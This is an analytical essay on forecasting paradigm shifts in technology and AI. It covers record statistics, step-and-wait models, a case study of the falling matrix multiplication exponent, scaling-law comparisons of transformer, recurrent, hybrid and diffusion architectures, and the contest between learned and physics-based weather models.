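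### World records

A field with thousands of recorded advances would allow a better estimate of how large the next one will be. In *Power Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, Erdil and Sevilla found one in speedrunning, a hobby in which players compete to finish a video game in the shortest time. They collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories and fitted

log log(R(t)/R(t+1)) = α + β·log t + ε,

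where R(t) is the t-th record time in a category and ε is random noise. The formula makes the typical improvement shrink as a power of the number of records so far. Over the first 50 records β averaged −0.93, so the tenth improvement is typically nearly nine times smaller than the first.

Each category has its own α and β, but the model assumes that they come from normal distributions shared by all categories. In this random-effects model, records from other games help estimate α and β for a game with only a few records. The same approach would be useful for a young AI paradigm.

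Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first ten records in each category and predicted the size of 1,481 later improvements. The average error was 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for a forecaster who always predicts no improvement. On a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, the model was only slightly better than that forecaster, at 3.20% against 3.33%. A few very large improvements dominate that measure, and none of the models predicted them. The method therefore forecasts ordinary progress better than sudden advances.

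Erdil and Sevilla had sparser data for machine learning, with 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks up to November 2021, fewer than four per benchmark on average. They converted error rates to log-odds, fitted the 254 benchmarks with enough results, and predicted the last improvement on each. The average error was 10.6%, compared with 16.9% when predicting no improvement. An alternative model in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, and there is no definitive evidence of a power law on these benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*.

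The scatter around the trend is the most useful result for forecasting jumps. Erdil and Sevilla estimate that at most about one in fifty new records is an improvement ten times larger than recent ones. Assuming a normal distribution with their fitted noise gives one in sixty. On a typical benchmark, the tenth improvement would cut a 20% error rate to about 19%, while one ten times larger on the log-odds scale would cut it to about 12%. If a benchmark gets three new records a year, the one-in-fifty figure implies a 26% chance of at least one such jump within five years.

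That probability also includes records that a larger budget or better data can produce without a new paradigm. The model also leaves out lasting changes in the rate of progress. Erdil and Sevilla saw clear trend breaks in only a few of the 25 speedrunning series, and never more than one per series, which is too few to test any model of such breaks.

### Steps and waits

Many technologies stand still for years and then improve at once. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, built a model for this pattern, which they called Step And Wait. It has one equation for the size of the next improvement and another for the time until it arrives. Both quantities follow gamma distributions, which are flexible distributions for positive numbers. In its simplest form, the expected size of the next step is

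M(b + sum of past steps)/(M·n + a − 1),

where n is the number of past steps and a, b and M are numbers estimated from all the technologies together. With no past steps, the forecast is an average for technologies in general. As steps accumulate, it moves towards the technology's own average. The expected wait has a formula of the same kind, so the model can make a forecast for a technology that has no record at all.

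Sood and colleagues tested the Step And Wait model on 25 technologies in six markets, including lamps, printers, monitors and car batteries. They held back the last five years of each record and predicted them with Step And Wait and several other models. For a second set of results, they added information such as the technology's year of introduction and the number of competitors.

| Model | Predicted path | Median error, history alone | Median error, added information |
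|---|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | steps | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | flat | 0.24 | – |
| Logistic | S-curve | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | S-curve | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | S-curve | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Exponential | steady growth | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Step And Wait performed best, but among the forecasts from history alone, predicting no change beat every smooth curve. The model's average wait between steps is 5.7 years for galvanic batteries and almost 20 for incandescent lamps, so a five-year forecast of no change was nearly correct for much of the sample.

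A median also gives little weight to the cases with large errors, which matter most here. Averaging the 25 errors that Sood and colleagues list for the models with added information removes Step And Wait's advantage, giving 0.41 for Step And Wait, 0.41 for the logistic curve and 0.42 for the exponential. Step And Wait was nearly perfect for technologies such as arc lamps and copper cables, but it did worse than the exponential for light-emitting diodes, laser printers and magneto-optical discs, where every model had large errors. It predicts standstills well but predicts how they end no better than the smooth curves do.

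Unlike two straight trend lines, the model allows paradigms that advance in steps to exchange the lead several times. Liquid-crystal monitors first overtook cathode-ray tubes in resolution in 1996, then fell behind for a few years before passing them for good in 2001. Sood and colleagues suggest that their model could have helped Sony, which kept investing in tubes, but they did not make the forecast from 1996 data. A forecaster could get odds from the model by simulating many sequences of steps and waits for both rivals and counting how often the challenger is ahead on the chosen date. The published test evaluates only single predicted paths, not these odds.

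### Progress as the best of many tries

Economists have a model that explains why advances would come in jumps. Researchers make many attempts, each a random draw from a distribution of possible results, and the state of the art is the best draw so far. John Muth used this model in the 1980s for manufacturing costs, and Samuel Kortum used it in the 1990s for productivity.

For any continuous distribution, the chance that none of the next k attempts after the first n sets a new record is n/(n + k), because the best of all n + k attempts is equally likely to be any of them. This is the Lindy rule again, with attempts counted from the start of the search instead of years. If researchers make the same number of attempts every year, new records become rarer, with each wait about 2.7 times as long as the previous one.

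Erdil and Sevilla point out that, unlike in this model, the waits between records in both speedrunning and machine learning stay constant or lengthen slowly. The model can still fit if the number of attempts is assumed to grow exponentially, for example because every new idea can be combined with all the old ones. But a modeller who is free to choose both the distribution and the rate of attempts can fit any sequence of records, so the fit explains little.

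Whether progress is smooth or sudden depends on the upper tail of the distribution of results, meaning how quickly results become rarer as they get better.

| Distribution of attempts | Average next record | Chance that the next record is at least 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread between 0 and 12 | 11 | none |
| Exponential with a mean of 1 | 11 | 1 in 22,000 |
| Power law with exponent 2 | 20 | 1 in 4 |

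If the results of attempts have a ceiling, improvements shrink as the record approaches it. If their distribution has an exponential tail, improvements stay the same size on average, so each is a smaller fraction of the record. If the tail follows a power law, a new record is just as likely to double the old one after a thousand attempts as after ten.

Forecasting a leap requires estimating the tail of the distribution, which contains few data. Suppose a benchmark has had 15 improvements that fit a power law with an exponent of 2. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from about 1 to 3, so the chance that the next record will be at least ten times the current one could be anywhere from one in ten to one in a thousand.

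The model also assumes that all attempts come from the same distribution. This is reasonable for thousands of adjustments to the transformer, but a new paradigm changes the distribution, and past attempts contain no information about the new distribution's tail.

### Detecting a break after it has happened

A forecaster who can't predict a trend break may still hope to notice one quickly. How long this takes depends on how noisy the record is. Suppose the drift changes by δ, the yearly volatility is K, and there are m years of data from before the break and n from after it. The difference between the two average rates, measured in standard errors, is

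δ / (K·√(1/m + 1/n)),

and by the usual convention it has to reach about 2 before the break counts as real.

Suppose a challenger and an incumbent have both been improving 3-fold a year, and the challenger suddenly starts improving 6-fold a year, so δ = log 2 = 0.69. With five years of earlier data and a volatility of 0.5, the forecaster needs about 3.6 years of new data to be confident that the challenger's trend has changed. In that time the challenger gains almost 12-fold on the incumbent, so it could make up a tenfold deficit before the change became statistically significant.

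The same break never becomes significant if the volatility is 1.0, because five years of data from before the break is too little to estimate the old rate precisely enough. With twenty years of such data, the break would become significant after about 14 years. More frequent measurements would help only if the noise were measurement error.

A single jump is much easier to see. At a volatility of 0.5, a 7.2-fold advance within one year is 3.6 standard errors from the trend, so forecasters can detect it immediately, even if they don't yet know how it affects the slope.

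Testing for breaks more often or at more possible dates also produces more false alarms. Someone who tests once a year at the 5% level for ten years has up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Searching over many possible dates, as Epoch AI did for its capability index, requires a stricter standard. Epoch AI's data ended twenty months after the break it found.

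Once a break in the trend is confirmed, the forecaster should stop using the data from before it. That leaves only a very short record, so when the forecast is most interesting, the error bars on the slope widen.

### A test case: matrix multiplication

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices (square tables of numbers) takes about n³ operations by the method taught in school. Researchers have looked for methods in which the number of operations grows as a smaller power of n. The smallest possible power is called the matrix multiplication exponent, ω. It can't be below 2, because the answer alone contains n² numbers.

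For a long time people assumed that multiplying two n-by-n matrices took on the order of n³ operations. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), Volker Strassen set out in 1969 to prove that two-by-two matrices require eight multiplications, and found a way to do it with seven. Applying his method repeatedly to blocks of a larger matrix lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, or about 2.807.

| Date | Best known exponent | Fall since the previous row |
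|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | – |
| 1969 | 2.807 | 0.193 |
| 1979 | 2.780 | 0.027 |
| 1981 | 2.496 | 0.284 |
| 1987 | 2.3755 | 0.12 |
| 2024 | 2.371339 | 0.004 |
| August 2026 | 2.371177 | 0.0002 |
| 24 September 2026 | 2.258 | 0.113 |
| 2 October 2026 | 2.25 | 0.008 |

The computer scientist François Le Gall told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the gains after 1987 were "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". All of them came from refining one technique, the laser method. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues refined it further with the help of Google DeepMind's AI in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026). They increased the number of adjustable quantities in the calculation from about 25,000 to 7 million and lowered the upper bound on the exponent by 0.00016.

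A month later, an internal OpenAI model had brought the exponent ω below 2.258 and then to 9/4. (The dates come from OpenAI's preprints, as cited in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026).) On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4.

The table gives the probability that each method would have produced at the end of 2025 for a fall of at least 0.1 in the best known exponent within five years.

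| Method | Evidence used | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | yearly changes since 1987 | practically zero |
| Random walk | yearly changes since 1969 | 26% |
| Random jumps | two falls of at least 0.1 in the 56 years after Strassen | 16% |
| Lindy rule | 38 years since the last such fall | 12% |
| Record statistics | latest improvement of 0.0002 | practically zero |
| Step And Wait | seven steps since 2010 | about 2.370 in 2030 |
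| Search model | known variants of the laser method | none |

The two random walks use the same formula but are fitted to different years. Since 1987 the yearly changes had been so small that a fall of 0.1 was more than a hundred standard deviations away. The longer record includes the jumps of 1981 and 1987, which the formula treats as ordinary volatility. Farmer and Lafond's advice to use the whole record would have helped here, although a bell curve poorly describes a series that barely changes in most years.

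The record statistics fail because they scale the next improvement to recent ones. A fall of 0.1 was about 470 times the latest improvement, and with the noise that Erdil and Sevilla measured on AI benchmarks, a ratio that large has a probability below one in a hundred million. The Step And Wait row uses the average step and wait since 2010. Its forecast would have been roughly right about the next step, in August 2026, but completely wrong five or six weeks later.

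In the search model, the limits of the old approach were known. Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall had proved that a wide class of variants of the laser method could never bring the exponent below 2.3078. No number of further attempts within that class would have reached 2.25, and the new proof came from outside it. It starts with the multiplication of polynomials. Two polynomials with a coefficients each seem to require a² multiplications, but 2a − 1 are enough. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, re-proved the result and reduced it to a comparison between this low cost and the amount of matrix multiplication that can be extracted from polynomials:

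a^(4/3) ≤ (2a − 1)^(3/ω).

For this to hold as a grows, 4/3 can't exceed 3/ω, so ω is at most 9/4.

Some of the improvement could have been found decades earlier. Doğan and colleagues show that applying the new way of separating overlapping calculations to an object Strassen described in 1987 already gives an exponent of 2.321, lower than any the laser method achieved in the following 39 years. This supports Byrnes's point that simple, valuable ideas can go unnoticed for a long time, so a long standstill is weak evidence that nothing is left to find.

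Break detection would have flagged the September result at once. Jumps and changes of slope coincided in many of AI Impacts' trends, but a forecaster who therefore expected faster progress after this jump would have been wrong. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) soon proved in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* that no combination of the new proof's ingredients could go below 9/4, and the November proof showed that no other method could either. Many experts had expected the answer to be 2. According to Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was less surprised by the value 2.25 than by the possibility of proving any limit above 2.

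The exponent also describes only how the number of operations grows for ever larger matrices. It ignores constant factors, which can outweigh everything else at the sizes AI chips handle. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October argument gave no matrix size at which the new method would be competitive. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) has since supplied an explicit algorithm, but a forecaster interested in training costs would still have had to ask separately whether the advance changed them.

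One leap can't show whether 12%, 16% or 26% was the best forecast, especially since matrix multiplication is an interesting example only because a leap occurred. But it counts heavily against the methods that gave a probability of practically zero, because they didn't allow for an approach outside their data. All the odds in the table also come from results that human mathematicians achieved almost entirely without AI. Someone who expected in 2025 that AI would soon work on famous open problems had good reason to raise λ, but couldn't tell from the previous 56 years of results how much to raise it.

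## Can small experiments show which architecture will win at large scale?

Once someone has published a new architecture, developers can train small versions of it and of the incumbent, measure how fast each improves as training compute grows, and extrapolate over compute instead of time. This method can compare the two architectures years before there are enough yearly changes to apply the overtaking formula, but it can't give odds for ideas that nobody has had yet.

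### Where two scaling laws cross

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives a model's error as a function of training compute, data or size. For language models the error is usually the loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the words that actually came next. In the simplest version,

loss = E + A·C^(−α),

where C is training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The rest is the removable loss. It equals A when C is one unit, and the exponent α determines how fast it shrinks.

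An architecture with a higher A and a higher α starts behind and eventually catches up. If both architectures have the same floor, we can set their losses equal and solve for the crossover compute:

C* = (A₂/A₁)^(1/(α₂ − α₁)).

Suppose we measure C in units of 10¹⁵ FLOP, the challenger's removable loss at one unit is 30% higher than the incumbent's (so A₂/A₁ = 1.3), and the incumbent's exponent is 0.08.

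| Challenger's exponent | Crossover compute |
|---|---|
| 0.08 | never |
| 0.085 | 6×10³⁷ FLOP |
| 0.09 | 2.5×10²⁶ FLOP |
| 0.095 | 4×10²² FLOP |
| 0.10 | 5×10²⁰ FLOP |

Training an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model takes about 2.5×10²³ FLOP. With a scaling exponent of 0.10, the challenger would catch up at 1/500 of that compute, but with an exponent of 0.09 it would need 1,000 times that compute. An error of 0.01 in one exponent therefore changes the predicted crossover point by a factor of about 500,000.

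Errors of that size are hard to avoid because the experimenter has to detect small differences in loss from a limited number of noisy runs. Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, raising the exponent by 0.01 shrinks the challenger's removable loss by an extra 4.5%, and raising it by 0.02 shrinks the loss by an extra 9%.

The 500,000-fold figure is a little unfair to the method, because it fixes the gap at 10¹⁵ FLOP, far below the scale of real experiments. Suppose instead that the experimenter has measured the gap at 10¹⁸ FLOP and found the challenger's removable loss to be 21% higher. If the exponents differ by 0.01, the crossover is still near 2.5×10²⁶ FLOP, but if they differ by 0.02 it is near 1.6×10²², a change of 16,000-fold. In general,

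orders of magnitude left until the crossover = log₁₀(ratio of removable losses) / (α₂ − α₁).

If the challenger is only 2% behind in the largest experiment, it needs about 7 times more compute to catch up in one case and 3 times more in the other. Small experiments can forecast a crossover that they have nearly reached, but they are unreliable when the crossover is many orders of magnitude away.

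The floors also make the crossover hard to predict, because nobody can measure them directly. In the row with an exponent of 0.09, assuming A₁ = 2, the crossover moves from 2.5×10²⁶ to about 10²⁵ FLOP if the challenger's floor is 0.01 lower than the incumbent's. If its floor is 0.01 higher, the crossover moves to about 10³⁰ FLOP, and the challenger falls behind again at still larger budgets.

### Hybrids that may run parallel to the transformer

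Merrill and colleagues fitted scaling laws to a transformer, a purely recurrent model and a hybrid with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. They trained each at seven sizes, from 60 million to one billion parameters, and measured its loss after five amounts of training text, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. They used the same data, optimiser settings and evaluation for all three.

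The recurrent layer, Gated DeltaNet, stores its memory in a fixed-size table S, which it updates for each token:

S(t) = a·S(t−1)·(I − 2b·k·kᵀ) + v·kᵀ.

The factor a, between 0 and 1, scales down the old contents. The bracketed term removes, or even reverses, what the table held under the key k, and the last term writes a new value v under that key. To read the memory, the layer multiplies the table by a query. In the seven-billion-parameter hybrid, this table takes about one megabyte per layer however long the text is, while a standard attention layer needs 512 megabytes for 32,000 tokens.

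The small table limits the recurrent model's recall. In tests with artificial code, the model could follow a long series of changes to a variable but recalled only 68% of entries correctly from a list of 128. The transformer was better at recall and worse at following changes. Only the hybrid stayed close to perfect when a task required both skills.

For the scaling laws, Merrill and colleagues used a formula that separates parameters N from training tokens D:

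loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

If a developer splits compute optimally between the two, removable loss falls as a power law in compute with exponent αβ/(α + β). The last column of the table gives this exponent for the published fits.

| Architecture | α | β | Exponent for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.115 |
| Hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 0.111 |
| Purely recurrent | 0.183 | 0.227 | 0.101 |

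Taken literally, these exponents favour the transformer at very large scale. In projections from the same fits, however, the hybrid's lead grows with compute, which is possible only if the fits also gave the hybrid a lower loss floor. Merrill and colleagues found no clear evidence that the floors differ, and no statistically significant difference between the exponents. At 10²² FLOP, they project that the hybrid's loss will be 0.042 lower than the transformer's, with a 95% interval from 0.14 lower to 0.06 higher.

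To get a clearer answer, they assumed that all three architectures share an exponent of 0.22. The hybrid's data coefficient B was then 83.7 and the transformer's 94.9, with intervals that don't overlap. If nothing else differs, this 12% lower coefficient means the hybrid needs 1.8 times fewer tokens to reach the same loss, because (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) = 1.8. Under these assumptions, the two curves are parallel and never cross.

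Scaling laws fitted to the small runs, which used at most about 10²¹ FLOP, also predicted the losses of two models trained with over 200 times as much compute. The hybrid reached a loss of 2.14 and the transformer 2.17, each within 0.3% of its prediction, so the laws correctly predicted the ranking and roughly the size of the gap. For a 32-billion-parameter transformer, however, the prediction was off by 1.7%, or 0.03, which is as large as the gap between the two architectures.

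Merrill and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect parallel curves. They treat language as a huge number of separate tasks, some common and most rare, each of which a model learns after seeing enough examples. The curve's slope, or exponent, then depends on how quickly tasks get rarer in the text. A more capable architecture needs fewer examples of some tasks, which lowers the curve without changing its slope. If this is right, whichever architecture wins a careful test at medium scale will keep its lead. But the evidence fits the theory imperfectly. A version of the recurrent layer that should have been less capable scaled about as well as the full one, and Gundlach and colleagues found different exponents for LSTMs and transformers.

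Rankings can also change within the tested range. Merrill and colleagues built another hybrid with Mamba-2, a recurrent layer from the state-space model family. It beat the transformer at most sizes but lost at the largest, one billion parameters, scoring 0.698 against 0.682 (lower is better). With only one run per size, it is impossible to tell whether the ranking changed because of scale or by chance.

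### A modern LSTM

The most extensive comparison favours xLSTM, a purely recurrent design, over the transformer. xLSTM is a successor to the LSTM that can process all the tokens of a text in parallel during training. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models of the two types, with 80 million to seven billion parameters, using between 2.8×10¹⁸ and 8.5×10²² FLOP each. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget in that range.

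xLSTM's advantage comes mostly from using fewer operations to relate tokens to one another, which allows a larger model to be trained on the same compute budget. When each model had the best size for its budget, transformers and xLSTMs of the same size reached nearly the same loss. The researchers trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, where attention already takes a noticeable share of the compute. The advantage should therefore grow on longer sequences and shrink on shorter ones, and a transformer with a more efficient form of attention could reduce it.

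The comparison may also favor xLSTM. xLSTM's developers ran the comparison, based the training recipe for both designs on xLSTM's, and used the transformer design from Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Still, tuning alone can't easily explain a steady lead across more than four orders of magnitude of compute. That lead also weakens the case against recurrence in general, since the poor scaling of LSTMs evidently doesn't extend to every recurrent network. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be over a thousand times larger than any that Beck and colleagues tried.

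### When text is scarce

Which architecture or training method works better can depend on how much text is available as well as on compute. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict each token from the ones before it. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in randomly hidden tokens using the text on both sides. Earlier studies, which trained models on each piece of text only once, found that diffusion models needed up to 16 times more compute than autoregressive models to reach the same loss.

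In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared diffusion and autoregressive models when developers run out of new text and have to reuse it. They trained 100 models of each type, with 7 million to 2.5 billion parameters, on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens, repeating the text up to 800 times. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and more passes made it worse because it was memorising the text. The best diffusion model reached a lower loss of 3.55 after 500 passes and was still improving.

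From the fitted scaling laws they derived the critical compute, above which diffusion wins, for a given number U of different tokens:

critical compute ≈ 190 × U^2.174.

| Different tokens available | Critical compute |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 5×10¹⁹ FLOP |
| 500 million | 1.6×10²¹ FLOP |
| 80 billion | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 10 trillion | 3.5×10³⁰ FLOP |

The compute in the first row is about 16,000 times what the Chinchilla rule (roughly 20 tokens per parameter) would use on so little text. To test the formula, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained a 2.3-billion-parameter diffusion model on 500 million tokens, and it beat the best autoregressive model on seven of nine benchmarks. The last two rows extrapolate much further. If they hold, a company with 10²⁶ FLOP should prefer diffusion only if it has fewer than about 80 billion tokens. Leading language models train on trillions, so the result matters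 more for fields with little data, such as robotics or medicine, than for the overall comparison between diffusion and autoregressive models.

Autoregressive models may also be able to gain the same advantage. Prabhudesai and colleagues suspected that diffusion does well because random masking makes the model predict words in many different orders. They trained autoregressive models on shuffled versions of the text, and with 16 orderings the loss came close to diffusion's. Two simpler changes, randomly removing attention weights and randomly hiding input tokens, did not help. The training settings came from earlier work on autoregressive models, which if anything favoured those models. But all the runs used the same moderate weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and a stronger penalty might have delayed memorisation.

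### MiniMax's return to full attention

The Chinese company MiniMax mixed full attention with Lightning Attention, a recurrent kind that needs less compute, in its production model MiniMax-Text-01. On the standard benchmarks of the time, small hybrids looked just as good as models with full attention. At a larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, in which a model has to use one piece of information to find the next. In October 2025, MiniMax (2025) explained why M2, a later model with 230 billion parameters, used full attention in every layer.

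MiniMax had designed a small test for the multi-hop weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up. But the company could not tell whether the test would still predict real performance at the next scale. Harder tasks also need far more compute before a difference becomes statistically significant. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) gives some theoretical support for the weakness. It proves that, to chain lookups together, a block of recurrent layers with a single attention layer needs memory that grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size. Real models stack many such blocks, so the proof doesn't show that they must fail.

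MiniMax also tried sliding-window attention, in which some layers attend only to nearby tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) gives the results. The first five rows show results before fine-tuning, and the others show results after it.

| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad exam) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
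| The same in 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation learned from the prompt | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Customer service, telecom | 32.5 | 21.0 |

A developer who looked only at the first three rows would have adopted the hybrid. Both designs had almost the same general ability, and the hybrid's weakness appeared only when the text was long or the model had to learn from it.

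The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), by contrast, reports that sliding-window hybrids matched or even beat full attention once the layers had learnable "sinks", which let a token attend to almost nothing. MiniMax doubts that sinks explain its own failure. It had started from models already trained with full attention, and it thinks those models had formed long-range attention patterns that further training could barely change.

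MiniMax's later work supports that explanation. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, June 2026) describes a third approach, in which a small extra network picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens and the main layer attends only to those. The paper compares this approach with full attention in models of 109 billion parameters trained on three trillion tokens. The loss curves were nearly indistinguishable. On a retrieval test with 8,000 tokens, full attention scored 79.8, the sparse model trained from scratch 84.2, and a sparse model converted late in training 77.2. The success of a less compute-intensive kind of attention may depend on when the developer introduces it, in which case a quick conversion would be a poor test of the idea.

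MiniMax has since released M3 with this sparse attention, so it abandoned full attention again within eight months. It had predicted that the benefits of efficient attention would emerge as texts got longer. *Trouble in LA LA Land* (tscholak, 2025), a reply by a developer of hybrid models, objected to readers who took the decision to use full attention in M2 as proof that efficient attention had no future, because MiniMax had not said that.

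### What the strongest open models use

In the same month as MiniMax's explanation, its competitor Moonshot published Kimi Linear. This model replaced most full-attention layers with Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet that Moonshot later used in K3. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, led all open-weight models on a broad index of benchmarks on 3 December 2026. It scored 337, compared with 368 for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring proprietary model.

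K3.1 Pro also replaces some of K3's remaining full-attention layers with sparse ones, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The Qwen3.5 row below comes from *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026).

| Model | How it reduces the cost of attention |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | recurrent layers, and sparse attention in some others |
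| MiniMax M3 | sparse attention to selected blocks |
| Qwen3.5 | three recurrent layers for each full-attention layer |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | sliding-window layers mixed with full attention |

All of these models use attention, but none uses full attention in every layer. Developers agree that doing so would take too many computing resources for long texts, but they haven't settled on a replacement. K3.1 Pro's lead is also weak evidence for recurrent layers, because Moonshot gave it extensive reinforcement learning in hundreds of subject areas at the same time. K3 scored close to the best proprietary models on popular benchmarks but lagged in mathematics and cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* suggests that this pattern could come from distillation, which is unrelated to the architecture.

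### What the loss leaves out

Loss is an average over all the tokens in a text, and most tokens are easy to predict from the few sentences before them. A model can therefore have a good average while failing at the rare token that depends on something 100,000 tokens earlier. In Merrill and colleagues' comparison of seven-billion-parameter models, the transformer did better on a retrieval test with 4,000 tokens (95.8 against 92.8), but the hybrid did better with 64,000 (76.9 against 70.9). Which model did better depended on the length of the text, which a scaling law for compute doesn't include.

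Speed also depends on context length. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) cites earlier work in which recurrent layers became faster than attention from about 8,000 tokens. We calculate from MiniMax's published formula that its sparse attention needs about as many operations as full attention at 4,000 tokens, half as many at 8,000, a sixteenth at 128,000 and a 28th at one million. In practice the gain was smaller, because choosing and collecting the blocks of tokens also takes time. The model read a million-token prompt 14 times faster and generated text 8 times faster.

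Software limitations can cancel an architecture's theoretical advantage. Chat services save time by storing the processed beginning of a conversation and by using a small model to draft several tokens for the main model to check. In 2025 MiniMax considered it an unsolved but solvable problem to make both techniques work with recurrent layers.

Reinforcement learning exposes weaknesses that don't show up in ordinary training. MiniMax ran into serious problems with numerical precision when it applied reinforcement learning to M1, an earlier model with Lightning Attention. The company reports that Lightning Attention layers are far more sensitive to rounding than full attention. One likely reason is that a recurrent layer computes each state from the previous one, so small errors can accumulate over a long answer. A scaling law fitted to pretraining loss does not measure this sensitivity.

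### What a fair test would hold fixed

A fair comparison gives both architectures the same text, tokenized the same way, and the same compute. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token is inadequate here because it omits the operations that compare tokens, which is where the more efficient designs save the most. Beck and colleagues counted those operations separately. Experimenters should also report the time taken on real chips and repeat the comparison at several text lengths.

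Tuning is harder to equalise. Identical settings favour one design if they were chosen for it, as they were for xLSTM in one study and for the autoregressive models in another. A fairer comparison would try the same number of settings for each architecture at every size and use the best ones. MiniMax adds that architectures react differently to training data, so a result may reverse when the data mixture changes.

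After the main phase of training, Merrill and colleagues trained their hybrid with twice the transformer's batch size (the amount of text per update) and a slightly different mixture of data, so its lead at that point is weaker evidence than the matched scaling runs. They also report a 14-point gain on texts of 64,000 tokens, but more than half of it came from a new method of adapting the model to long texts, and they report no transformer result with that method.

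Long-context performance should have its own scaling curve, separate from the one for ordinary loss. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports separate scaling laws for ordinary loss and for a long-context measure, fitted to a transformer and six hybrids trained on the same mixture of short and long documents. Researchers could also fit curves to scores after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning, although each data point would require more compute.

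Finally, the experimenter should publish the predicted winner and margin before training the largest pair. Merrill and colleagues' seven-billion-parameter models provide one such check, over a 240-fold increase in compute. With several dozen such pairs, a forecaster could estimate how often the architecture that leads at 10²¹ FLOP still leads at 10²³, much as Farmer and Lafond used hindcasts to test cost forecasts.

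## How well have people foreseen changes of paradigm?

Small experiments can compare two designs only once both exist. Forecasts made before then depend on judgement or trends, and few are precise enough to check. Weather forecasting is an unusually well-documented case, because experts wrote down whether they expected neural networks to overtake physics-based simulations, and meteorologists score both kinds of model with the same error measures.

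### The contest in weather forecasting

A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations for air flow and heat in each cell. Such models improved slowly but steadily for decades, thanks to faster computers, satellite observations and better treatment of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds. In a 2015 review in *Nature*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet put the gain at about one day per decade, meaning a five-day forecast is as accurate as a four-day forecast was ten years earlier.

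A learned model is a neural network trained on past weather to predict future states of the atmosphere from the current one, without using the equations. In February 2020, *WeatherBench* (Rasp, Dueben and colleagues, 2020) introduced a common test for these models. One of its two main scores is the typical error in 500 hPa geopotential. This quantity reflects the height at which air pressure drops to 500 hectopascals, usually about 5.5 kilometres, and it shows the large-scale pattern of highs and lows. Dividing the error by 9.8 converts it to metres.

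The leading physics-based model was the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Its error five days ahead was 334, or about 34 metres. A simple neural network had an error of 757, hardly better than the 816 from always predicting the average for that week of the year. Each extra day of lead time multiplies the IFS error by about 1.5 at this range, so a gain of one day per decade means the error falls by about 4% a year.

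Learned models improved much faster at first. Weyn and colleagues reached 611 later in 2020. In August, Rasp and Thuerey reached 499 in *Data-driven medium-range weather prediction with a Resnet pretrained on climate simulations* (2020), using a larger network first trained on 150 years of simulated climate. But they thought the remaining gap was "unlikely to be closed" by a purely data-driven approach, because there was too little training data.

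Schultz, Betancourt and colleagues (2021), in *Can deep learning beat numerical weather prediction?*, were more open to the possibility. They thought physics-based models might one day become obsolete, but that "a number of fundamental breakthroughs are needed" first. They gave no date or probability.

Two learned weather models from February 2022 gave mixed evidence of how such models would compare with physics-based ones. FourCastNet worked on a fine grid, but its five-day error was still 462.5 after averaging 100 forecasts. *Forecasting Global Weather with Graph Neural Networks* (Keisler, 2022) described a model trained on a single GPU for about $370 and found its accuracy comparable to that of the American and European physics-based models, at least on a coarse grid.

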